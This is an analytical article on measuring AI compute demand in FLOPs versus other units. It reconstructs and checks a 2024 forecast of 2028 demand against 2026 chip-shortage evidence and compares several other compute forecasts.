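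If use grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of use to capacity roughly triples each year. How soon that causes a shortage depends on current demand, for which the study gives a wide range. Its estimates for software engineers run from about 200 million output tokens per second, at Meta's average, to 4 billion, at Apple's limit. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the chips could generate 6 billion output tokens per second. At these growth rates, demand would overtake capacity in just over three years under the low estimate and in less than five months under the high one.

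The researchers conclude that a compute crunch is likely near, especially for agents with long contexts. They expect large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to make up for much of the difference. The growth rates, if they continue, support an eventual shortage, but a near one depends on demand being in the upper part of the range. Current traffic is much smaller than capacity. The worldwide estimate of 5 billion tokens per second includes input, so at eight input tokens per output token, about 560 million are output tokens, a thirty-sixth of what the chips could generate per second.

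### Networks, memory size and response times

A FLOP count also leaves out the speed of the connections between chips. DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread across many chips, so at every layer tokens have to be sent to the right experts and the results collected. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with ordinary data-center links of 50 gigabytes per second, this traffic alone takes 14.8 milliseconds per output token, which gives each user a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second. With the 900 gigabytes per second inside a GB200 rack, the theoretical maximum would be about 1,200, even though the number of operations per token is the same.

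For small messages, the delay before data starts to arrive matters more than the bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies this delay as a critical bottleneck for fast inference. Adding chips doesn't remove the delay and can lengthen it, because messages pass through more of the network.

Memory size limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes for each token of context, so one user with 128,000 tokens needs 66 GB, most of an H100's memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token and needs 9 GB for the same context.

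Two racks with similar FLOP/s ratings can suit quite different work. The Groq 3 LPX, which NVIDIA now sells, performs 315 petaFLOP/s, compared with 360 for a GB200 rack in FP8. It has 69 times the GB200 rack's memory bandwidth, but its 128 GB of fast on-chip memory is under 1% of the GB200 rack's memory capacity. Holding Kimi K2.6 in that memory would take four LPX racks. NVIDIA intends them to handle part of the decoding while ordinary GPUs do the rest.

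How long users will wait limits batch size too. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, 16 TPU v5e chips run a model with 30 billion parameters. With four users, each step takes 2.5 milliseconds, so each user gets 400 tokens per second and the system generates 1,600 in total. With 256 users, each step takes 21 milliseconds, so the system generates about 12,000 tokens per second but each user gets only 48. A provider that promises fast answers has to accept lower utilization and needs more chips for the same number of operations.

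### The case for FLOPs

Despite these problems, analysts still measure AI demand in FLOPs. The usual reasons are that they can count FLOPs from a model's design, add them up across workloads, and keep using the same count when the chips change. All three claims are mostly true.

Anyone who knows how many active parameters a model has and how many tokens it processes can estimate its operations without access to the machines. No other measure of demand allows this, although for closed models the parameter count is a guess.

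A model's design also doesn't completely determine its operation count, because the most efficient count can depend on the chip. Kimi's compressed cache adds attention operations but gives the chip less data to read, which is a good trade only when memory, rather than arithmetic, is the limit. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on attention methods that adapt to the hardware, compares Nvidia's H800 with the H20-3e, a chip for the Chinese market. The H800 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak and the H20-3e only 31, so a method tuned for the H800 can run into the arithmetic limit on the H20-3e.

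With FLOP counts, analysts can add training runs, chatbots and video generators into one total. Token counts can't be added this way because the number of operations per token varies between models. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes 155 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V2 and 2,448 billion, about 16 times as many, for Llama 3.1 405B. But a FLOP total doesn't show what kind of work the operations do, which affects how much chip time they need. On H100s, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours as training at 40% utilization and 1.3 million at the 21% utilization of DeepSeek's service. Decoding for one user at a time would take 83 million chip-hours.

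Replacing H100s with GB200s changes how long a job takes, how much electricity it uses and what it costs, but hardly changes the number of operations. This makes FLOP counts most useful for forecasts, since nobody knows exactly which chips will be running in 2030. The count still has to be given with its number format, because a chip that is very fast in 4-bit arithmetic is of little use for work that needs 16 bits.

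The alternatives do less well on these criteria, but each is better than FLOPs for some question.

| Measure | Countable from a model's design? | Adds up across workloads? | Survives a change of chip? | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Yes, if the developer discloses active parameters | Yes, within a number format | Mostly | How much arithmetic will future AI use require? |
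| Tokens | No | Only for similar models | Yes | How fast is the use of a product growing? |
| Chip-hours | No | Only on the same chip | No | How long will a job occupy a cluster? |
| H100 equivalents | No | Yes, for supply | Mostly | Who has more computing capacity? |
| Gigawatts | No | Yes | No | Can the grid support a data center? |
| Dollars | No | Yes | No | Can a company afford it? |

Unlike FLOPs, chip-hours include the time when arithmetic units are idle, so a provider that wants to know what its service costs should measure chip-hours rather than derive them from operation counts. DeepSeek's 1,814 chips ran for 43,500 chip-hours on the day described above. It priced those hours at $87,072 without having to assume a utilization rate.

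H100 equivalents are usually calculated from the peak rate, so they also ignore memory bandwidth. The H20-3e has about a seventh of the H800's peak rate, so it counts as roughly a seventh of an H100. But it has about 1.4 times the H800's memory bandwidth, which makes it faster at decoding for a single user. AI 2027 switches to memory bandwidth when it estimates how many AI research agents a company could run.

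The choice between counting FLOPs and counting memory bandwidth currently makes less difference to worldwide totals. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, with a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million reflecting uncertainty about chip variants. That equals the bandwidth of 21 million H100s, close to the 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. So the average chip has about the same balance between arithmetic and bandwidth as an H100, though individual chips differ a lot.

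Gigawatts are easy to observe from outside and matter to whoever builds the power supply, but the work a gigawatt can do keeps changing. AI 2027 projects that the power per H100 equivalent will fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027. The type of service matters even more. At 400 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA's advertised best-case figure is 35 times as many tokens per megawatt from its newest GPUs and Groq racks together as from a GB200 rack.

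Spending in dollars covers everything a buyer needs, including memory and networks, but it is only loosely related to the amount of arithmetic the hardware can do. By AI 2027's estimates, Google spent $22,000 on servers per H100 equivalent in 2024 while Microsoft spent $39,000, mainly because Google designs its own chips. Memory prices loosen the relation further. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the four largest AI chip designers spent about $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of the increase went to high-bandwidth memory.

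The same choice comes up outside data-center planning. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) considers measuring how much cognitive work AI systems do by counting basic computations. This avoids having to decide where one system ends and another begins, but he notes that the count depends heavily on estimates of utilization.

FLOPs are still the best of these measures for comparing world demand with supply several years ahead, provided that training and inference get separate utilization figures. Suppose annual demand consists of 0.1 QFLOP of training and 0.1 QFLOP of inference, both in BF16. If both run at 40% utilization, the chips need a peak capacity of 0.5 QFLOP per year. If inference reaches only 20%, they need 0.75 QFLOP per year.

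## Comparing demand with supply: a 2024 estimate for 2028

Few published forecasts compare AI demand with supply in FLOPs. The best documented was made in September 2024 by Azhar and colleagues for the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of the consulting firm BCG, and Exponential View, Azeem Azhar's newsletter and research group. To test the fear that generative AI would use up the world's computing hardware, they assumed high demand and moderate supply. Even so, they estimated that running the models would take only about 34% of the AI computing capacity in data centers in 2028. They concluded in Fortune (2024) that computing power would probably remain abundant.

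They published enough of their assumptions to rebuild most of the model, and there are now two years of evidence to check it against.

### Rebuilding the supply

The estimate starts with every data-center GPU that Nvidia shipped in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million in 2023, 42% more than the roughly 2.7 million it shipped in 2022. The researchers rated 650,000 of the 2023 chips as H100s and the other 5.8 million, from both years, at "A100 FP8 performance level". Assuming 50% utilization, they calculated about 7 × 10^28 FLOPs for 2023.

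The A100 has no FP8 performance level. FP8 arrived with its successor, the H100. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 624 trillion operations per second in INT8, both without sparsity. In a footnote about energy, the researchers use "about 500" trillion, which isn't on the data sheet either. But it does reproduce their baseline:

- 650,000 H100s × 1.98 × 10^15 = 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s
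- 5.8 million A100s × 5 × 10^14 = 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- 4.2 × 10^21 × 0.5 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 6.6 × 10^28 FLOPs a year

With the INT8 rating, the total would be 7.8 × 10^28, so the odd figure has little effect on the estimate. The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters more, since using BF16 rates for both chips lowers the total to 3.9 × 10^28.

The chip count itself looks reasonable. At BF16 rates, these GPUs equal about 2.5 million H100s, while AI 2027 counts 4 million H100 equivalents across all chipmakers at the end of 2023.

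SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip supply chain, expected AI computing power to grow roughly 60-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. The estimate used this forecast, then assumed growth of 60% a year through 2028, which gave about 4 × 10^30 FLOPs.

*AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2024) puts capacity growth at 50% to 60% per quarter since early 2023. At that pace, capacity at the end of 2023 was 3.4 to 4.1 times its first-quarter level, which leaves a factor of 15 to 18 for the next two years. Three more years of growth at 60% a year multiply that by 4.1. Supply in 2028 would then be 60 to 73 times the 2023 baseline, or 4.0 to 4.8 × 10^30 FLOPs.

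The match suggests that the 2028 figure is for chips in place at the end of the year. At 60% annual growth, the average stock over 2028 would be about 20% smaller than the year-end stock.

### Rebuilding the demand

Azhar and colleagues counted four kinds of use, all of them inference. Office workers would put questions to a model, agents would carry out whole tasks for businesses, Meta would generate personalized ads, and consumers would use chatbots and similar features at home. These are the main assumptions for 2028:

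- 20% of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% of large ones and 20% of government institutions use generative AI substantially.
- Each of their employees starts at 10,000 tokens a day, and the number grows by 60% a year, as fast as mobile data traffic grew between 2012 and 2022.
- Each employee also has one agent workflow a day, which takes 500,000 tokens in 2025 and about 2 million in 2028.
- The largest models use 15 trillion parameters per prompt. The average human prompt goes through 5 trillion, because many people stay with older models, and the average agent prompt through 3 trillion.
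- Meta shows 3.3 billion people 30 generated ads a day.
- Consumer demand is 15% of institutional demand, about the ratio of consumer to enterprise revenue for Microsoft Office 365.

The adoption rates looked high at the time. In 2018, under 4% of small and medium-sized American businesses used AI of any kind to produce goods or services, as did 26% of businesses with more than 5,000 employees. The token counts came from experiments, such as one in which an automated research assistant took around half an hour and one to two million tokens to write a brief.

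Agents dominate the total. At two operations per parameter per token, one agent needs

(2 × 10^6) × 2 × (3 × 10^12) × 365 ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOPs a year.

It takes about 340 million of them to reach 1.5 QFLOP. That is 20% of the roughly 1.7 billion people worldwide who work for a wage or salary, which is about what the adoption assumptions imply. For the remaining inputs, the table starts the growth in employees' tokens in 2024 and uses the earlier example of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per generated image for the ads.

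| Use in 2028 | Calculation | QFLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 340 million × 2 million tokens a day × 3 trillion parameters | 1.49 |
| Employees | 340 million × 66,000 tokens a day × 5 trillion parameters | 0.08 |
| Ads | 3.3 billion people × 30 images a day | 0.09 |
| Consumers | 15% of agents and employees | 0.24 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

This agrees with the published total of about 2 × 10^30 FLOPs and with the researchers' remark that agents account for most of the demand. The agent figure is based on 365 working days a year. With 250, it would be about a third lower.

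### 34% or 50%

Dividing the published totals, 2 × 10^30 by 4 × 10^30, gives 50%, but the headline figure is 34%. Rounding can explain the difference, but only if demand is between 1.50 and 1.55 QFLOP and supply is between 4.35 and 4.50 QFLOP. The unrounded values were therefore probably close to 1.5 and 4.4 QFLOP. In the reconstruction above, demand drops to 1.5 QFLOP if about 265 million workers have agents instead of 340 million.

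Both versions leave at least half of the supply unused, but the margin for error looks much smaller with the rounded totals. Demand could nearly triple before reaching supply if it is 34% of supply, but only double if it is 50%.

### What the headline leaves out

The demand total excludes training, although the supply total includes the chips used for it. The researchers concentrated on inference because a popular model performs far more operations for its users than it took to train. That may be true of a single finished model, and even a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would use only about 5% of the 2028 supply. But final training runs are only part of a developer's research, and research takes up most of Anthropic's compute. If inference for customers were a third of all AI compute in 2028, total demand would be 4.5 QFLOP, slightly more than the supply.

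Anthropic is an extreme case, because most companies that use AI don't develop models. But the demand total leaves out older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose ads.

The other weak point is the assumption of 50% utilization. Azhar and colleagues mention memory bandwidth as a reason chips fall short of their peak, but they apply the 50% to an 8-bit peak and to every hour of the year. On an H100, half the FP8 peak equals the full BF16 peak. DeepSeek's service reached only about 21% of the BF16 peak in February 2025, while Epoch AI's model of newer chips implies 133% for short requests because of 4-bit arithmetic.

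The table starts from 1.5 QFLOP of demand and 4.4 of supply and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Demand as a share of supply |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Average stock over 2028 instead of the year-end stock | 43% |
| Chips run 80% of the time at 40% utilization | 53% |
| BF16 instead of FP8, still at 50% utilization | 68% |
| Inference for customers is a third of all AI compute | 102% |
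| Efficiency of DeepSeek's service in 2025 | 160% |
| Efficiency of Epoch AI's model for short requests | 26% |
| Every model a tenth as large | 3% |

Hardware runs short once utilization falls below about 17% of the FP8 peak, even with no training. A cautious estimate of supply should have assumed utilization below 50%, or at least shown the result under a lower assumption. The last row has the largest effect, and it works in the opposite direction.

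### Models turned out smaller, and people use them more

The parameter counts have proved the least accurate part of the estimate. Azhar and colleagues started from a rumored 277 billion active parameters for GPT-4 and multiplied by 2.236, the square root of five, each year, which gives 15 trillion after five years. They chose this factor because they expected training compute to grow about fivefold a year and assumed that developers would split the increase evenly between more parameters and more training text. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, recommend this split for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of training compute.

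Those rules leave out the cost of running the model after training. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can save money by training a smaller model on more text than the rules recommend, and developers have done so. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with the recommended 20 or so.

On the 2024 trend, the largest models of 2026 would have about 3.1 trillion active parameters. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, has 32 billion. Closed models are probably larger, but their sizes are secret. Vladimir Nesov's latest guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series is 450 billion, a seventh of the trend. Prices can also be used to estimate size roughly. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells nearly at cost,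 so GPT-5.5 would cost about 3.8 times as much to run. If cost were proportional to active parameters, which is only roughly true, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion. The average model in 2028 could still reach 3 trillion, but only if models grow very quickly.

The token assumptions, by contrast, were too low. Two million tokens a day per agent was meant to be a bullish figure for 2028, "at the upper end of what is feasible with today's technology". Meta's 60 trillion tokens in a month average 23.5 million a day for each of its 85,000 employees, nearly 12 times as many. With as much caching as in the earlier coding example, about 5.4 million of those 23.5 million tokens would still need a forward pass.

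Meta isn't a typical employer, and far fewer than 340 million people work this way so far. But worldwide use also appears to be ahead of the scenario. In the reconstruction, all agents in 2028 together use 680 trillion tokens a day. Exponential View's own estimate for all AI use worldwide had reached about 440 trillion tokens a day by May 2026. With tenfold annual growth, it would have passed 680 trillion before the end of that summer, two years early.

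Running those 440 trillion tokens through 3 trillion parameters would have required 0.96 QFLOP a year, but the world's chips could supply only about 0.26 QFLOP in 2026 in BF16. Shorter number formats and caching let the same chips process more tokens, but the average model must still be far smaller than Azhar and colleagues assumed. Their two errors partly cancel, but the product is still much too high for 2026. At 100 billion active parameters, which is also a guess, the same tokens take 0.032 QFLOP.

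The consumer share is harder to judge. Only about a quarter of Google's tokens come through its APIs, so consumers probably account for a much larger share of tokens there than the 15% ratio suggests. In operations, however, the estimate allowed generously for consumers, since the 0.24 QFLOP in the table above would cover 200 chatbots like the billion-user one in the earlier example.

The ad assumption is even more generous. Meta would need 36 trillion images a year, over 700 times as many as people had made with Google's Nano Banana models by May 2026.

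### The chip forecast was early, then too slow

The model forecasts 4.4 QFLOP of supply in 2028 and growth of 60% a year, which implies about 1.1 QFLOP at the end of 2025. Supplying that much would take 34 million H100 equivalents running at 50% of their peak FP8 throughput. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents by then, of which 16 million were running. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 1.7 compared with chips sold and 2.1 compared with chips running.

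The same calculation gives about 140 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028, which may be too low. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, 100 million will be running at the end of 2027 and 140 million by about May 2028.

Nvidia's outlook also implies faster growth than 60%. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. If chipmakers add 30 million H100 equivalents in 2026, bringing the total sold to 50 million, and add 75% more in 2027 than in 2026, the total would double to about 100 million. Revenue is an imperfect guide to chip sales, since Nvidia can also earn more by raising prices, which some of its partners expect because memory has become so expensive.

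The chip stock estimate has been the most accurate assumption. It was off by a factor of two after one year, but the errors in model size and token use are much larger, and later growth in the chip stock looks likely to make up for it.

### Hardware ran short in 2026

Based on the model, Azhar and colleagues advised businesses to prepare for computing power that was "orders-of-magnitude more affordable", not for scarcity. For most of 2026, buyers of AI chips had the opposite experience.

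The clearest evidence that demand exceeds supply comes from Nvidia's results call in August. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's revenue could double in the following year, but the company expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers couldn't keep up. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said memory chips were the tightest constraint. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion for the current year. Doubling that gives $822 billion and 70% growth gives $699 billion, so about $123 billion of orders, or 15% of what customers said they wanted, would go unfilled.

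These statements come from a company describing demand for its own products. Customers who expect a shortage also have a reason to ask for more than they need, and Martin notes that Nvidia helps fund orders from AI labs and other large buyers. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on forecasts. An employee of a large reseller told Martin that companies wanting their own AI servers might wait eight to 12 months. Another dealer said most manufacturers quoted 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had built up stock, could ship some models in about two weeks. Nvidia's data-center revenue also kept rising, reaching $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November, 110% more than a year earlier.

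Rental prices are a better test, because they are what people pay for chips that already exist. The H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, although a four-year-old chip should get cheaper. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), which reports these figures from the trading platform Ornn, attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour at the time but does about 2.3 times as many operations, so the computing that cost $3.28 on an H100 cost $2.97 on a B200. The H100's price is volatile, however, and had moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within 30 days.

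The cloud company Nebius then announced that its list prices would rise by 17% for the H100 and 21% for the B300 from 1 October, as TMTPost reported in *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

Late in the year the signs became mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers "in recent weeks". But TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from 4 December, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that short-term rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November than in May. Both can be true if rents peaked in the autumn and have fallen since. In the same data, prices for 24-month contracts rose only 14%, which suggests that renters expect chips to become easier to get.

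This shows that the model's comparison can indicate ample spare capacity during a shortage, though it does not refute a forecast for 2028. Inference for all the world's tokens would have used 0.032 of the 0.26 QFLOP available in 2026, or about 12%, compared with the 34% forecast for 2028. The discrepancy must come largely from uses that Azhar and colleagues left out, such as research, training and older kinds of AI, and from chips that perform fewer useful operations than assumed. Providers also need enough chips for their busiest hour, but a yearly total averages out that peak.

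Scarce chips did not make AI expensive for everyone. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026, weeks before H100 rents rose. Smaller models and better software can make tokens cheaper even as the hourly price of a chip rises. Azhar's emphasis has shifted since 2024. The notes to a podcast episode Azhar released in late 2025 list a segment on "our insatiable appetite for computing".

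### The researchers' own warnings

Azhar and colleagues named three things that could still make computing power scarce. One was a supply chain disruption, in which trade restrictions or a conflict cut off the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced equipment. The 2026 shortage came from memory instead, without any such disruption. Azhar and colleagues had considered high-bandwidth memory, but thought SemiAnalysis's growth forecast already accounted for it.

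They also considered video, asking what would happen if OpenAI's video generator Sora produced all of the more than 30 million videos that people upload to TikTok each day. They expected "enormous pressure" on supply. At an illustrative 10^17 operations per short clip, generating those videos would take only 0.001 QFLOP a year. Longer videos and larger models could raise this a hundredfold, but it would still be under 3% of the supply they forecast.

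If services generated video separately for each viewer, a billion people who each watched 100 new clips a day would need 3.7 QFLOP a year, most of the 2028 supply. The researchers doubted that consumer demand would reach that level, because people who are used to free services would stop using them when the price went up.

They considered energy the most important risk. They estimated the electricity the inference would take on A100s, at 400 watts per chip. The total for the model's first year was about 40 terawatt-hours, compared with 300 to 400 for all the world's data centers at the time. They warned that energy would quickly become a limit once agents were widely used. On the same assumptions, 1.5 QFLOP in 2028 would require 190 million A100s running continuously and about 670 terawatt-hours. Nobody would do that work on A100s in 2028, and even H100s would need less than half as much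 electricity, about 300 terawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment.

The warning was well founded. Their main source for chip growth, Patel and colleagues, had already gone further in March 2024, arguing that a lack of data centers, not of chips, was holding back AI. Patel and colleagues' forecast that AI would need about 40 gigawatts of IT load worldwide by 2026 was a good one. Epoch AI's site data, scaled up to account for missing sites, imply about 34 gigawatts. In a 2026 publication on data centers in Northwest Europe, BCG calls power "the decisive constraint" on building them and reports long queues for grid connections across regions.

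## Why demand forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred

Azhar and colleagues' forecast of 2 QFLOP for 2028 is in the middle of a wide range. For 2030, the consulting firm McKinsey forecast 25 QFLOP of demand, while figures in the newsletter itsericding imply about 0.15, less than a hundredth as much. Most of this gap comes from how much computation each forecast expects a user to need. The number of users can't explain much of it, because billions of people already use AI and the world has only about eight billion.

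### How McKinsey reached 25 × 10^30

In the generative AI forecast McKinsey published in 2024, consumers account for about 70% of the operations, or 17.5 × 10^30, and businesses for the other 30%.

To estimate consumer demand, the analysts multiplied the number of users by interactions per user and operations per interaction. They counted basic interactions, such as drafting an email, separately from advanced ones, such as writing a long text or creating a picture. They then added demand from training, which they calculated by multiplying the number of runs per year by the number of companies that build models and the operations per run. In the base scenario, the average smartphone user has ten basic interactions a day.

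The forecast for business demand sorts uses into six types, estimates the value of each, and assumes companies would pay up to about 20% of that value. Five types cost less than that to run. The sixth, summarizing large or unstructured material such as medical scans, takes too much computing for the labor it saves, so the forecast predicts that companies won't adopt it widely. A large fall in the cost of computing could change that.

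The conservative scenario halves the number of consumer interactions and cuts the share of business value that companies capture by 2030 from 25% to 15%. The accelerated scenario has 50% more consumer interactions than the base scenario and faster business adoption. If operations change in proportion, the conservative total is about 13 × 10^30 and the accelerated total is at least 34 × 10^30. This range is narrow for such an uncertain quantity because the scenarios mainly vary how often people use AI and how quickly businesses adopt it. McKinsey doesn't describe a case in which each interaction takes ten times as many operations, or a tenth as many.

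McKinsey gives no period for the total. Read as a yearly figure, it is 25 QFLOP, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP/s on average.

This demand forecast is also partly a supply forecast. The analysts based their scenarios on how many silicon wafers chipmakers could deliver, and considered higher scenarios unlikely because of the factories and energy they would require. Even so, they expected a shortfall that would take three to nine new logic-chip factories to close. Their total is close to a simple projection of supply. If the world's AI chips can supply 0.4 QFLOP per year at the end of 2026 and capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they could supply about 16 QFLOP per year at the end of 2030. But the forecast can't be used as an independent test of whether there will be enough chips, because it was partly based on how many could be made.

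### A billion billion operations per interaction

McKinsey doesn't publish its figure for operations per interaction, but we can work it out from the total. The article estimates that there will be about twice as many interactions a day as online searches in 2030, and gives a figure of 28 billion in parentheses. That figure could be for searches or for interactions, so there could be 28 or 56 billion interactions a day.

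(17.5 × 10^30) ÷ (365 × 28 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs

(17.5 × 10^30) ÷ (365 × 56 × 10^9) ≈ 0.9 × 10^18 FLOPs

The second reading fits the other inputs better. At ten interactions a day per smartphone user, 56 billion daily interactions implies 5.6 billion users. 28 billion implies only 2.8 billion users, but more than half the world's population already has a smartphone.

Either way, an interaction takes about 10^18 operations. Azhar and colleagues assumed 5 × 10^15 for drafting a short article, so McKinsey's figure is 170 to 340 times as high. Several things could explain the difference:

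- **Training.** The consumer total includes training, but McKinsey expects most of the operations in 2030 to be inference. Removing training would therefore probably lower the figure by less than half.
- **Several prompts.** McKinsey defines an interaction as "a series of prompts". Ten prompts would account for a factor of ten.
- **Images and video.** At the 2.5 × 10^15 operations in the earlier example, an image takes less than the short article, so images don't help. A short video at 10^17 would, but even one video per interaction would leave a factor of about 9 to 17.
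- **Larger models.** In 2024, many forecasters expected the number of active parameters to keep rising quickly.

Together, these items can account for the gap, though no single one does. Ten prompts on a model ten times as large would take 5 × 10^17 operations. If training made up a third of the total, the figure would rise to 7.5 × 10^17 per interaction, close to the lower figure. Many other combinations would also fit.

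The result is far too high for drafting an email, but not for an agent task. The 50-call agent task described earlier takes 3.5 × 10^17 operations on a model with 100 billion active parameters, without caching. McKinsey's figure would cover two to five such tasks. Its forecast could therefore turn out about right because of agents, which its examples from 2024 don't include.

### A forecast of 0.15 QFLOP

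Eric Ding, an independent analyst who writes itsericding, adds up training and inference demand from different kinds of models. The figures below are in ronnaFLOPs, or thousandths of a QFLOP.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 6.5 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Images and video | 3.9 | 16.7 | 41.9 |
| Self-driving and other autonomy | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Total | 12.1 | 32.9 | 65.7 |

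Ding expects growth of about 79% a year through 2030. Starting from the 2025 total, that would give 0.22 QFLOP in 2030. But the forecast also lists a growth factor for each year, with 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2 for 2028 to 2030. Multiplying the 2027 total by these three factors gives 0.15 QFLOP. The two calculations agree if the 79% growth is measured from the 2024 total.

Ding's forecast for language models already looks too low. At 40% utilization, Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 bought about 6.5 ronnaFLOPs, or 13 a year, roughly what Ding expected from every language model in the world. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could supply another 17 a year. Both estimates depend on assumed utilization, but utilization would have to be less than half the assumed level for the two companies' total to fall to Ding's figure.

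The video figures may include work that data centers will never do. Much of the increase comes from "world generation", in which a model creates a three-dimensional scene and ordinary graphics software then draws it. Ding attributes more than 75% of the video demand to this drawing, which today takes place on users' own devices. If the same share applies to images and video together, drawing would account for about 31 of the 65.7 ronnaFLOPs in 2027.

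The slowdown after 2027 in Ding's forecast matters more than either problem. If demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year from Ding's 2027 total, as chip capacity has recently, it would reach 1.0 QFLOP in 2030, almost seven times Ding's forecast for that year.

A faster growth rate can close the whole gap with McKinsey. The consulting firm Deloitte expects demand for compute to grow four- to fivefold a year through 2030. Applied to Ding's total for 2025, that rate gives 12 to 38 QFLOP in 2030. Deloitte's rate may be too high for all AI combined, because it is close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has found in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, and total demand need not grow as fast as the largest training runs.

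### Other forecasts, in operations and in gigawatts

In a 2026 estimate from the research organization Rethink Priorities, Shiller calculates that AI running on 1% of the world's power would be limited to about 10^23 FLOP/s, or 3 QFLOP over a year. The limit might be 10^24 FLOP/s, or 32 QFLOP over a year, if AI were lucrative enough. These limits on supply don't show that anyone will want that much compute, but McKinsey's forecast is near the top of the range.

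| Forecast | Year | QFLOP per year | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| itsericding | 2030 | 0.15 | Use of each kind of model, with slowing growth |
| Azhar and colleagues | 2028 | 2 | Agents, employees, ads and consumers; inference only |
| Shiller | None | 3 to 32 | Limit set by electric power |
| Deloitte's growth rate, from Ding's 2025 total | 2030 | 12 to 38 | Four- to fivefold growth a year |
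| McKinsey | 2030 | 25 | Interactions, business value and possible chip output |

Epoch AI projects only the number of large training runs. It expects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by early 2027 and over 200 by early 2030. These counts can't be used to calculate how much training adds to demand, because 200 runs would take 0.02 QFLOP at 10^26 operations each and 2 QFLOP at 10^28.

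Other forecasts measure power, and they differ less. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* projects 156 gigawatts of AI data-center capacity by 2030. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the group behind AI 2027 expected 435 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031 expects slower growth because of chipmaking bottlenecks, and projects 370 gigawatts by 2031. If McKinsey and the AI 2027 group count the same equipment, their forecasts differ by a factor of less than three. Power forecasts are closer partly because forecasters can use announced projects and the limits of existing factories, while forecasting operations from use also requires guessing what future models will look like.

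Power and spending forecasts still change quickly. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, as EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports. Its reasons included slower revenue growth at AI companies, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers.

### Fewer operations for the same result

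Forecasts of operations are especially sensitive to algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed for a given result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. When developers train several models with the same methods and data, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

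capability ≈ k × ln(training FLOPs) + b.

Better methods raise b, so a model can reach the same capability with less compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A year of progress is therefore worth a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives fourfold progress a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is 1 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that a related quantity, the least training compute any model has needed to match an existing capability level, falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

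All of these figures are for training, while most demand forecasts consist mainly of inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that, among models with the best performance for their price, the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open models, whose prices should be close to cost because anyone can offer them, and divided the fall in price by the improvement in hardware. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 4.6-fold a year and hardware improved 1.43-fold, which leaves a 3.2-fold annual improvement from algorithms.

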